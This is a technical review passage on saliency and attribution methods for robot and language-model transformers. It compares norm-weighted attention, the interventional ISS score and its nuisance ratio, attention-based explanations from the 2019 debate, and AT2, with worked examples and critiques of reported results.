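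Norm-weighted attention also misses cancellation, because it scores each contribution separately. If one wall patch contributes (0.2, 0) and another contributes (−0.2, 0), both score 0.2, although together they add nothing. If the outputs of two heads cancel in the same way, averaging their lengths still gives 0.2, so it is safer to add the vectors from all heads before measuring the length. Even a long contribution may point in a direction that later layers do not use.

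Keys have lengths too, and a longer key does not necessarily attract more attention. The score between a query and a key is

q · k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Suppose a query of length 2 meets a key at 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5. Lengthening the key from 1 to 4 raises the score from 1 to 4. At 120 degrees, where the cosine is −0.5, the same change lowers the score from −1 to −4. If a patch's key points away from most queries, the patch will receive more attention with a short key than with a long one. Ranking visual tokens by the length of their keys therefore requires knowing which way the queries point.

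### A test on driving actions

*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) applies norm-weighted attention to a vision transformer that predicts which driving actions are possible in a street scene. It chooses from moving forward, slowing down, turning left and turning right, and several can be correct at once. The model receives a single image and no instruction. Because it outputs labels, its task is simpler than producing joint angles, but it still connects an image to an action.

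Their method, Smooth Noise Norm Attention, works as follows:

1. In every layer, multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding converted value.
2. Multiply the result by the gradient of the chosen action's score with respect to the attention weight. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the weight rose slightly. Set negative products to zero.
3. Average over the heads and add the identity matrix to account for the residual connection.
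4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together, as in attention rollout.
5. Add random noise to the image five times, average the last layer's gradients over the five noisy copies, and multiply the result from step 4 by this average, entry by entry.
6. Read the row of the class token, an extra token that collects information for the classifier, and turn its scores into a heat map.

To save memory, Zhu and colleagues multiply attention weights by vector lengths before combining anything else. In a small vision transformer with 384 entries per token, storing a full contribution vector for every pair of tokens would take 384 times as much memory as storing one score per pair. Their method gives the same score as that of Kobayashi and colleagues, because multiplying a vector by a positive attention weight multiplies its length by the same weight.

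Anyone reimplementing step 4 should check the order of the layers. Zhu and colleagues write the product with the first layer on the left, whereas rollout puts the last layer there. Each row in their matrices belongs to a query, so tracing the class token's row back to the image requires starting from the last layer. Taken literally, their formula would start from the first, although this may only be a matter of notation.

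They compared maps by masking the patches with the highest scores, up to 20% of the image, and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. They used 1,000 test images and three ways of masking: replacing pixels with the image's average colour, setting tokens to zero, and setting attention weights to zero. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy after masking to accuracy before, summed over several amounts of masking. A more negative number means the map's highest-scoring patches mattered more to the model's accuracy.

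| Map | Pixels replaced | Tokens set to zero | Attention set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | −1.06 | −0.92 | −0.48 |
| Norm-weighted attention, last layer | −1.23 | −1.26 | −1.35 |
| Attention and gradients, all layers | −1.33 | −1.35 | −1.35 |
| Smooth Noise Norm Attention | −1.49 | −1.50 | −1.40 |

The first two rows best show how much the length helps, because their maps use the same layer and differ only in the weighting. The weighted map did better under all three kinds of masking, and the gap was largest when the masking removed attention itself. We would expect this if some strongly attended patches had short value vectors, since cutting off attention to them would then remove little information.

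The length's contribution to the full method is harder to determine. The map in the third row already combines attention and gradients across all layers. Smooth Noise Norm Attention adds both the lengths and the averaging over noisy images, and either could account for most of the remaining improvement. The full method also takes more computation, since it needs gradients from several runs, while norm-weighted attention needs only one run and no gradients.

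The results are a reason to try norm-weighted attention on a robot policy, with the action tokens as queries. But they don't support the token norm as Zhang and colleagues compute it, because none of the maps compared used the plain length of a token's vector.

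## Why are the two scores used as baselines, and how did they compare with an intervention-based score?

Attention scores and token norms serve as baselines mainly because both come from a single run of the policy and need no labelled images or further training. The versions Zhang and colleagues used need only SigLIP's part of that run. Both scores also produce a kind of heat map that most researchers have seen before.

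Engineers also use the attention score to choose which image tokens to discard when speeding up a VLA. According to *Beyond Attention Magnitude* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the usual criterion is the total attention a token receives, which is the same column sum as in the attention baseline. Their tests, which kept only 45 of the 256 image tokens in a policy called CogACT, cast doubt on this criterion. When the robot had to move one object near another, keeping the 45 most attended tokens gave 80% success, compared with 74% for a lower-ranked set. The lower-ranked set did better when the robot had to open or close a drawer.

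The difference in computing time is large. Zhang and colleagues timed one run of π0.5 at 0.079 seconds and an Interventional Significance Score (ISS) map with 100 masks at 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to about 10.4 for 200. The robot computes a new chunk of commands every 0.4 seconds, so a ten-second trial contains 25 chunks, and mapping them all with 100 masks each would take a little over two minutes. Zhang and colleagues accept that this rules out live monitoring, but it is fast enough for an engineer investigating a failed trial the next day.

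ISS doesn't need labels or retraining either. It also doesn't need access to the policy's internals, because it only alters the images and records the commands. Attention and norm maps need that access, so ISS would be the only one of the three available for a policy that a company offers only through a remote interface.

### How ISS works

ISS adapts a method for image classifiers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random parts of an image, recorded the classifier's probability for a class such as "cow", and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. Pixels that were often visible when the classifier was confident became bright. ISS instead gives a high score to pixels that were often hidden when the robot's movement changed. For one moment in a trial, it works as follows:

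1. Run the policy on the original image V and record the commands a*.
2. Draw a random 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is 1 (keep) with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise 0 (blur).
3. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image. The result is the mask m.
4. Mix the image with a blurred copy of itself: Ṽ = m ⊙ V + (1 − m) ⊙ V_blur.
5. Run the policy on Ṽ and compute the squared distance between the new commands and a*, written δ = ‖π(Ṽ) − a*‖².
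6. Add δ to the score of every pixel that the mask blurred.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with N = 100 masks, and divide each score by N(1 − p), the number of times a pixel should have been blurred on average.

In one formula, the map is

S = (1 / (N(1 − p))) Σ_k δ_k (1 − m_k)

To cover a whole trial, the procedure computes such maps at regular intervals and interpolates between them.

Each of the grid's 49 cells covers about five of SigLIP's 256 patches, so the six-patch cup is about the size of one cell. Petsiuk and colleagues also shifted each mask by a random number of pixels, which makes the map finer. Without such shifts, ISS can't separate a cup from a stain right next to it.

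Anyone reproducing the maps also needs to check the meaning of p, because Zhang and colleagues describe it in two ways. They call it the probability of keeping a cell in their algorithm and the masking probability in their tuning experiment. The formula only works with the first meaning, under which an average mask blurs 70% of the image rather than 30%.

### A wall with no effect still gets a score

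Suppose that blurring the gripper adds 1 to δ, blurring the cup adds 4, and blurring the wall adds nothing. Each mask blurs each of the three with probability 0.7. When a mask blurs the wall, it often blurs the gripper or the cup as well, and the wall's score includes the change they cause. The expected scores are

- 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 for the gripper,
- 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 4.7 for the cup,
- 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.5 for the wall.

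The ranking is correct, but the wall's score is three quarters of the cup's even though the wall has no effect. *RISE* has the same property. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the RISE score as the average prediction when a given pixel is included, so nothing is subtracted. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that regions can be ranked without subtracting the shared part, but that part does affect measures that use the size of the scores, including one of their own tests.

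It also makes the map noisier. If the 100 masks blur the wall 77 times instead of the expected 70, the formula still divides by 70, and the wall's score rises by a tenth to about 3.85, above the gripper's expected 3.8. About one region in thirteen would be blurred at least that often by chance. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error and, in this example, cut the standard deviation of the wall's score from about 0.32 to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues prefer the fixed divisor because it is unbiased and can't come close to zero, but with 100 masks and a 70% chance of blurring, the actual count would almost never be near zero either.

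More masks would help too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid when it applies *RISE* to photographs of industrial products. At the speed measured for π0.5, explaining a single moment with that many masks would take about three and a half minutes.

Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks and p = 0.3 because this setting changed the robot's commands least in their tuning experiment. This is a strange criterion, since it selects for masks that have little effect rather than for accurate maps. The average change per mask also shouldn't depend on the number of masks. Yet on unfamiliar tasks with p = 0.3, the reported error was 0.0095 for 50 masks, 0.0064 for 100, 0.0070 for 150 and 0.0090 for 200. They sampled 500 episodes for each setting, so the differences may just reflect which episodes they drew.

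### What blurring leaves visible

Blurring removes fine detail but preserves a region's colours, so a plain beige wall looks almost the same afterwards. If the policy had learned to rely on the wall being beige, blurring would barely change its commands, and ISS would miss the shortcut. This matters because Zhang and colleagues give wall colour as an example of a nuisance.

Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions of an image did little to mislead a good classifier, which could usually fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. They therefore removed regions by setting them to a constant value. But a region filled with grey has sharp edges that were never in the training images, and the network may react to those. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region that a classifier could mistake for a balloon.

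### From distributions to distances

In theory, ISS measures how much the policy's probability distribution over actions changes, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The squared distance in step 5 is a cheap substitute. If both distributions are Gaussian with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ² in every dimension, then

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²)

and the two measures differ only by a constant factor.

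But a flow-matching policy like π0.5 doesn't have to produce a Gaussian. If the arm can go round an obstacle on the left or the right, a slight blur might switch the arm from one route to the other. The squared distance would then be large even if the policy's probabilities for the two routes had hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and restrict their argument to tasks with one dominant movement.

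Their derivation also assumes that the masks are the only source of randomness. For π0.5, this holds only if every run starts from the same noise. Otherwise the commands would differ from a* even if the image were unchanged, and every region's score would rise.

### Three versions of the nuisance ratio

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Nuisance Mass Ratio to turn a map into a single number. They ran their tests in a simulator, which can label every pixel exactly. The nuisance region is every pixel that doesn't show the robot arm, the objects in the task, or what supports those objects, such as the table. The ratio is the share of the most important part of the ISS map that lies in this region. A policy that depends only on the arm and the relevant objects should score close to zero.

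But they describe the calculation in three ways, which can give very different results. For example, an image of 100 patches might have four task patches that score 10 each and 96 wall patches that score 1 each.

| Method of calculation | Nuisance ratio |
|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring patches until they hold 10% of the total score, then count how many are wall | 0 |
| Take the highest-scoring 10% of patches, then count how many are wall | 0.60 |
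| Divide the wall's total score by the total score of the whole map | 0.71 |

The first version is the formal definition. The second matches how the researchers say they processed the ISS maps, except that they ranked pixels instead of patches, so it probably produced the main results. The third is in the appendix on the two baselines. The example uses the same scores for all three versions, so any difference in the ratios comes from the version used, and ratios from different versions can't be compared.

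Outside a simulator, users have to supply the labels themselves. Zhang and colleagues expect them to rely on a segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, and warn that its errors would carry over into the ratio. For example, if the model mislabeled a stray bottle as part of the task, the bottle would be left out of the nuisance region.

### One policy and 41 tasks

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of each of the 18 training tasks in AGNOSTOS, a benchmark that uses the robot simulator RLBench. They then tested the policy on the benchmark's 23 other tasks. It succeeded in 29% of trials on the 13 tasks that share similar objects or motions with the training tasks, and in 17% on the ten that have no such overlap.

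The fine-tuning trained small matrices added to Gemma and the action expert. Zhang and colleagues don't mention adding any to SigLIP. If SigLIP had none and its own weights stayed fixed, the attention and norm maps of any image would be the same before and after fine-tuning, so neither map could reveal a shortcut that the policy had learned from the 3,600 demonstrations.

### Do the maps change when the movement changes?

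For their main comparison, which they call a fidelity study, Zhang and colleagues altered the background in 1,000 randomly chosen episodes by adding a noisy texture, warping the image by shifting pixels up to 25 places, or blurring random blocks. They then measured how much the policy's commands and each saliency map changed, and computed the correlation between the two changes across episodes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a map always changed in proportion to the commands, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship.

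It is not entirely clear which of each method's three correlations belongs to which alteration, because the main text lists texture, warping and blocks, while the caption of the bar chart lists warping, blocks and texture. The caption's order is probably right, since the first value reported for each method is close to the appendix's correlation for warping on the unfamiliar tasks alone (0.79 for ISS, 0.60 for attention and 0.48 for the norm).

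| Alteration (probable order) | ISS | Attention score | Token norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Blurred blocks | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Texture | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

ISS outperforms attention by 0.14 to 0.16 each time, and attention outperforms the norm by a similar margin. Attention in the encoder captures a good part of whatever this test measures.

ISS had an advantage in this test. It measures how the commands change when parts of the image change, and the test compares it with how the commands change when the background changes. The baselines contain no information about the commands. This doesn't make the test invalid, since a faithful map should track the policy's output, but we would expect ISS to do better than the baselines even if it were only moderately good.

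The overlap is greatest for the blurred blocks, which Zhang and colleagues made with the same 7 × 7 grid, blur and p as the masks in ISS. Their formula for this alteration also omits the restriction to the background, so the blocks may have covered the cup and gripper too. But if the caption's order is right, the reuse didn't visibly help ISS. Its lead over attention was 0.15 for the blurred blocks, about the same as for the other two alterations.

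A more basic problem with judging a map by its changes is that a correct map can score badly. If a policy steers by a stain on the wall, adding texture makes the stain look different, so the arm moves differently. A faithful map is bright on the stain before and after, because the policy relied on it both times. The map then scores badly because it has barely changed while the commands have changed a lot.

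A map can also score well without being faithful. Altering the background changes more pixels in episodes where more of it is in view, which could produce both a larger change in the commands and a larger change in any map that responds to the image at all. Even a map of pixel brightness might have reached a correlation well above zero. Without such a control, it's hard to say how much of attention's correlation of 0.64 reflects what the policy relies on.

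### Stability under noise

A second test checked whether the maps stay the same when the policy's behaviour does. Zhang and colleagues first added noise to whole images and kept the roughly 200 episodes (5%) in which the commands changed least. They then added noise to only the background in these episodes and compared the maps before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps are identical apart from overall brightness.

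| Map | Similarity of maps | Reported change in commands |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Attention score | 0.959 | 0.002 |
| Token norm | 0.999 | 0.011 |

The token norm was the most stable of the three scores but had the lowest correlations in the fidelity study, so stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A map with the same value everywhere in every image would get a perfect stability score of 1, and SigLIP's final normalisation can make token norms nearly equal, depending on where one measures them.

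The high value for ISS is also less impressive than it looks, because of the shared part in its scores. In the earlier example, the gripper, cup and wall scored 3.8, 4.7 and 3.5. Suppose the noise swapped the scores of the two most important regions, the gripper and the cup, so that the new scores were 4.7, 3.8 and 3.5. The cosine similarity between the old and new scores would still be 0.98. If we subtract the shared 3.5 from every score, it falls to 0.47.

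The last column of the table, the change in the policy's commands, is puzzling. Drawing a map doesn't alter the policy, so this change should depend only on the images and the noise. All three rows should show the same number if they used the same episodes and noise. The runs for the token norm may have used different episodes or different random noise, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

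This affects their conclusion that ISS offers the best trade-off between stable maps and stable commands. On their chart, ISS beats attention because its maps are more similar and the change in commands is the same. ISS beats the norm only on the change in commands, which doesn't depend on the choice of map, so the norm ranks first if we ignore that measure.

### Whose fault is a bright wall?

In the front view of the task "close jar", the token norm had a nuisance ratio of 0.76, so about three quarters of the brightest part of its map lay on irrelevant background. Zhang and colleagues describe the attention map as similarly scattered. The ISS map highlighted the robot arm in the front view, and the gripper's fingers and the jar's lid in the wrist view.

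Whether 0.76 is a bad ratio depends on how much of the front view the nuisance region fills, and Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two. If a map ranked pixels at random, the share of its brightest pixels in the nuisance region would, on average, equal the region's share of the image. So if the region fills 76% of the front view, the norm map did no worse than chance, and if it fills 40%, the map favoured the region.

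The ratio for ISS wasn't always low either. When they altered the images for the same task with noise, texture, warping or blurred blocks, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 in the wrist view, from 0.21 to 0.38 in the overhead view and from 0.24 to 0.56 in the front view. The highest value came after warping, when more than half of the brightest part of the ISS map was on the background.

They take a high ratio in an attention or norm map as a sign that the map wrongly highlights irrelevant features, but a high ratio in an ISS map as a sign that the policy relies on such features. This difference is fair only if we already have good reason to trust ISS more. The "close jar" maps can't provide that reason, because they would look the same if the policy did rely on the background and ISS had missed it.

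A test without labelled regions would avoid this problem. For *RISE*, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell, so a map could score well for highlighting the road under a car if the classifier relied on the road. A version for robot policies could measure how fast the commands change. It would have scored all three maps by how much the regions they highlight affect the policy, though ISS would still have had an advantage because it is built from similar interventions.

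### The nuisance ratio and success

The most practically promising result is a correlation of −0.77 between the ISS-based nuisance ratio and the success rate. Policies tended to succeed less often on tasks where more of the important image regions lay in the background. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio predicts how well a policy generalises.

They tried five cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 20% of the map, and chose the top 10% because it gave the strongest correlation. Picking the best of five on the same data inflates the result, but probably not by much, since they report only slightly weaker correlations at 1% and 20%.

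The number of data points is more misleading. The chart has 205 points because it plots 41 tasks under five random seeds each, but the seed hardly matters for many tasks. In the detailed results, 13 of the 18 training tasks had the same success rate under all five seeds. The chart therefore has closer to 41 independent points than 205. With 41, a correlation of −0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.61 to −0.87, which is still a strong relationship.

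The cause of the correlation is unclear. A small object leaves more of the image as background, which could raise the ratio, and it may also be harder to grasp. The correlation also pools the training tasks with the others, although success was far higher on the training tasks. If the ratio differs between the two groups for any reason, pooling alone could produce part of the correlation. A separate correlation for the 23 unfamiliar tasks would be more informative about generalisation.

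Failure might also raise the ratio. If the maps come from the robot's own trials, a failed trial can leave the gripper over an empty part of the table, where the wrist camera captures little except background. Computing the ratio only from the first few images of each trial, before success or failure is decided, would help to rule this out.

In a plain-language summary for the conference, Zhang and colleagues write that robots that relied more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments. But every result comes from one fine-tuned version of π0.5, so their experiments compare tasks rather than robots. They have not tested whether the ratio could help an engineer choose the more reliable of two policies, and they list tests on other models as future work.

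### The missing rivals

Zhang and colleagues define their nuisance ratio for any saliency map and name attention scores as an example, but they report its correlation with success only for ISS. Calculating the correlation for the baselines would have taken little extra work, because they already had the attention and norm maps and the simulator had already labelled the background. If the correlation for attention had reached −0.7, an engineer could get nearly the same warning with a small fraction of the computation.

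An even simpler baseline is the share of the image that the nuisance region covers, which is also the ratio we would expect from a random map. If that share alone correlated with success at −0.6, most of the −0.77 correlation would reflect scene layout rather than what the policy relies on.

The attention baseline could also have been stronger. Like attention in the encoder, attention from the action tokens to the image tokens comes from a single run, but it can respond to the instruction and the movement. ISS beat two maps computed from the encoder, so we can't tell from these results whether it would beat attention from a later part of the same policy.

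Zhang and colleagues also did not test a map based on gradients, which measure how much the commands would change if each part of the image changed slightly. Such maps are feasible for robot policies. *Beyond performance* adapts Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for image classifiers, to a policy called Octo, and uses it to examine why Octo fails in an industrial simulation. A gradient map needs one run forwards and one backwards through the network, so it would take far less computation than 100 masks. One of Zhang and colleagues' ideas for making ISS faster is an approximation that uses these gradients.

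## Do attention weights explain a transformer's output?

ISS did better than an attention map from SigLIP, but attention weights from other parts of a policy might still explain its output well. In 2019, language-processing researchers debated whether attention weights can explain a model's output at all. Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they used small recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. But some of the reasons they found for attention's failures also apply to robot policies.

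### "Attention is not Explanation"

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions, and judge how two sentences relate logically. In most of these networks, a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards) turned each word into a vector h_j. A single attention layer averaged the vectors, and a final layer made the prediction:

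ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_j α_j h_j)

where α_j is the attention weight of word j, θ holds the parameters of the final layer, and σ converts the result to probabilities.

If attention weights explain a prediction, the most attended words should also matter most by other measures. Jain and Wallace used the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

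Across the datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. For film reviews, τ with gradients was 0.37, which means that attention and gradients ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On almost every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention.

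Jain and Wallace also replaced the weights. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. With a different set of weights that emphasised "was", it gave practically the same probability. Even randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. A heat map of the original weights would therefore highlight "waste" without showing that the word decided the prediction.

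They then searched systematically for such alternatives, making the weights as different as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the new weights differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as belonging to diabetes patients. A few words probably indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

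### Why the weights can matter so little

The formula for the prediction shows how this can happen. Let h̄ be the average of the word vectors, and let e_j be the difference between word j's vector and that average. The attention weights add up to 1, so

Σ_j α_j h_j = h̄ + Σ_j α_j e_j

Replacing the weights α with α′ changes the result by Σ_j (α′_j − α_j) e_j. If the word vectors are similar, every e_j is short, and even drastically changing the weights has little effect. A BiLSTM can make the vectors similar because it mixes information from the whole text into each one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Mohankumar and colleagues that identified this similarity as a reason attention fails to explain such networks.

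Jain and Wallace's own results fit this account. When they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. For film reviews it rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

A robot policy's attention map could also change a lot with little effect on the robot's movement. For example, if a hundred wall patches had nearly identical tokens, shifting an action token's attention from the left half of the wall to the right half would barely change the movement.

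### Erasing the most attended words

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews.

Removing the most attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but often neither removal changed the predicted class. In networks with a recurrent encoder that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the class for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

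Serrano and Smith then removed items one by one, starting with the most attended, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should take few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer than a random order, but ranking the items by the gradient with respect to their attention weights worked better still. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on.

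The encoder again made a large difference. With a convolutional encoder, where each word's vector contains information only from nearby words, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. Without any encoder, the prediction changed even sooner, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Attention therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to importance when each vector represents a single word, and a worse one when the encoder has spread information across the text.

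### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative attention weights. A trained network uses the same parameters to compute its attention weights for every text. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they could have found weights that no trained network would produce across a whole dataset. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such alternatives did not perform as reliably as the learned weights.

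This objection weakens the argument from the film review. If no trained network would attend to "was", it matters less that one can be forced to. But the objection doesn't explain the weak correlations between attention and leave-one-out, which removes a word from the input without changing the network. It also doesn't explain why gradients outperformed attention in Serrano and Smith's tests.

According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), the other part of the reply was that the answer depends on the definition of explanation. A review might contain both "waste" and "awful", either of which would be enough for a negative prediction. If an explanation only has to give one sufficient reason, a map that highlights just "waste" is acceptable, even though another map could highlight "awful". Jain and Wallace accept that this may satisfy some people,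 though they would prefer a map that shows both.

An engineer who is worried about the wall needs a stricter definition. If the wall and the cup were each a sufficient reason for the output, a map that left out the wall would mislead her. Under this definition, she can use attention weights to choose which regions to test, but she still has to test them.

### From one attention layer to many

The 2019 correlations don't transfer directly to a robot policy. In Jain and Wallace's networks, all the information about the text passed through a single weighted average. OpenVLA's language model has 1,024 attention heads, so a patch that receives little attention in one head can still affect the robot's movement through another. Serrano and Smith also cautioned that attention with several heads, or between the tokens of a sequence, might be easier or harder to interpret than the kind they tested.

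Information also mixes between tokens in a robot policy. If the wall's token consisted mostly of information about the cup, the attention map could show a bright wall although the policy relied on the cup's pixels. Tracing an action token's attention back to the original patches, as attention rollout tries to do, can therefore reverse the ranking of the cup and the wall.

A patch can also affect the output by changing the attention weights themselves. If an action token receives y = Σ_j α_j v_j, where α_j is its attention to token j and v_j is that token's value, then a small change in the pixels x_k of patch k has the effect

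∂y/∂x_k = Σ_j α_j ∂v_j/∂x_k + Σ_j v_j ∂α_j/∂x_k

The first sum covers changes in what the tokens pass on, and the second covers changes in where the action token attends. A stain on the wall could make the action token attend to a different cup while receiving almost no attention. An attention map would then highlight the cup and miss the stain that caused the choice. Jain and Wallace excluded the second sum from their gradients by holding the attention weights fixed. Leave-one-out scores include this effect, but overall they agreed with attention no better than the gradients did.

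### A weight has no sign

Attention weights are always positive, even for tokens that make an output less likely. Suppose OpenVLA is choosing an interval for a sideways movement and gives "left", towards the red cup, a probability of 0.6. A blue cup on the right gets 30% of the attention. When an engineer removes the blue cup from the image, the probability of "left" rises to 0.8. The blue cup had been lowering that probability, but the attention map would show it equally bright if it had been raising it.

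Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens with what they call the faithfulness violation test:

1. Find the item x* (a word or image region) with the largest explanation score, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove it and compute ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*), where f is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.
3. Count a violation if the score of x* and ΔC have opposite signs.

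Attention weights are never negative, so a violation means that the model became more confident after losing its most attended item. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank. The table gives the share of violations for review ratings (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

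| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

All three combinations use the gradient with respect to the attention weight. Liu and colleagues conclude that a score must be able to show suppression as well as support. Their results support this conclusion, but the lack of a sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying attention by the gradient's sign alone makes some scores negative but leaves the same item at the top of the ranking. Multiplying by the gradient's size alone keeps every score positive but can change the top item. This reduced violations at least as much as multiplying by the sign on all three datasets, so raw attention also often picked the wrong item.

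One weakness of the test is that it counts any rise in probability after the removal as a violation, even a tiny one. In an image with many regions, removing one might change the probability by a thousandth in either direction, so some of the 40% could be such cases.

Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors did not solve the problem, because lengths can't be negative either. When Liu and colleagues added layers to their smaller text classifiers, violations increased for almost every method they tested. Violations may therefore be more common in policies with dozens of layers, although the classifiers had a different structure.

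Combining attention with gradients doesn't guarantee a signed score. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply the two but first set negative gradients to zero, which again discards evidence of suppression. They then use the products to calculate Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with the average amount it adds to all possible groups of other players. In the simplest of their three versions, a group's value is the sum of its tokens' scores. Each token therefore adds its own score to every group, and its Shapley value equals that score.

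For a policy that outputs joint angles, a single sign per patch isn't enough. π0.5 predicts 16 commands with eight values each, and a patch could increase some of these 128 numbers and decrease others. ISS has no sign either, because it squares the change in the commands. An engineer doesn't need a sign to learn whether the wall matters, but it becomes important if she reads a bright region as the reason the arm moved towards it.

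### One coefficient per head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for attention weights. It studies which parts of an input influence the text a language model generates, and defines a part's influence by how the output changes when that part is removed. Averaging attention over all layers and heads worked well for some models but poorly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini.

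This is partly because attention heads do different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. As the model wrote its answer, one head in layer 19 attended to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the three field goals. Other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word.

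Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head its own coefficient. The score of input part i is

τ_i = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh a_lh(i)

where a_lh(i) is the attention that the generated tokens pay to part i in head h of layer l, and θ_lh is that head's coefficient. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. AT2 learns them as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 inputs together with the texts the model generated from them.
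2. For each input, hide a random half of the tokens, on average, by blocking all attention to them. Do this 32 times and record how probable the original text is each time.
3. Add up the scores of the tokens that remained visible, and adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (on a logit scale).
4. Keep the coefficients and use them for new inputs without hiding anything.

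In tests on three language models, AT2 consistently did better than gradients and plain averaging of attention weights. It did about as well as a method that runs the model many times on each new text with some tokens hidden, then fits a linear model to the results. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task at hand. Scoring a new text took less than half as long as running the model once, even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights. These results show that attention weights can contain enough information to predict the effect of removing a token, even in models where their plain average is a poor guide.

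There is no simple rule for choosing heads without such training. The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models. A robot researcher who averages attention over the middle layers because that worked on one policy could therefore get a poor attention map on another.

The coefficients also help a little with attention's missing sign, meaning that attention weights don't show whether a token supports or opposes an output. The coefficients can be negative, so attention from a head that usually attends to suppressing tokens can count negatively. But each head has only one coefficient, so if the same head attends to the red cup, which supports a movement, and the blue cup, which opposes it, both contributions have the same sign.

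Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and tested AT2 with the same kind of intervention, which gave it an advantage over plain averaging, much as ISS had over its baselines. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the effects of interventions with little compute. But AT2's results depend on both the attention weights and 64,000 extra runs of the model, so they don't show that an attention map explains the output without such training.

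Training AT2 could still be worthwhile for a robot policy. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for ISS, 64,000 runs of π0.5 would take about 55 minutes, the same time as making 640 ISS maps with 100 masks each. With one map per chunk of commands, 640 maps would cover just over four minutes of robot movement, so AT2 would take less computing time for anyone who wants to analyse more than that. The training would need to measure how much the commands change instead of the probability of a text. It should also alter the camera image instead of hiding tokens inside Gemma, because neighbouring tokens may already contain information about a cup when its own token is hidden.

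### High attention without an effect

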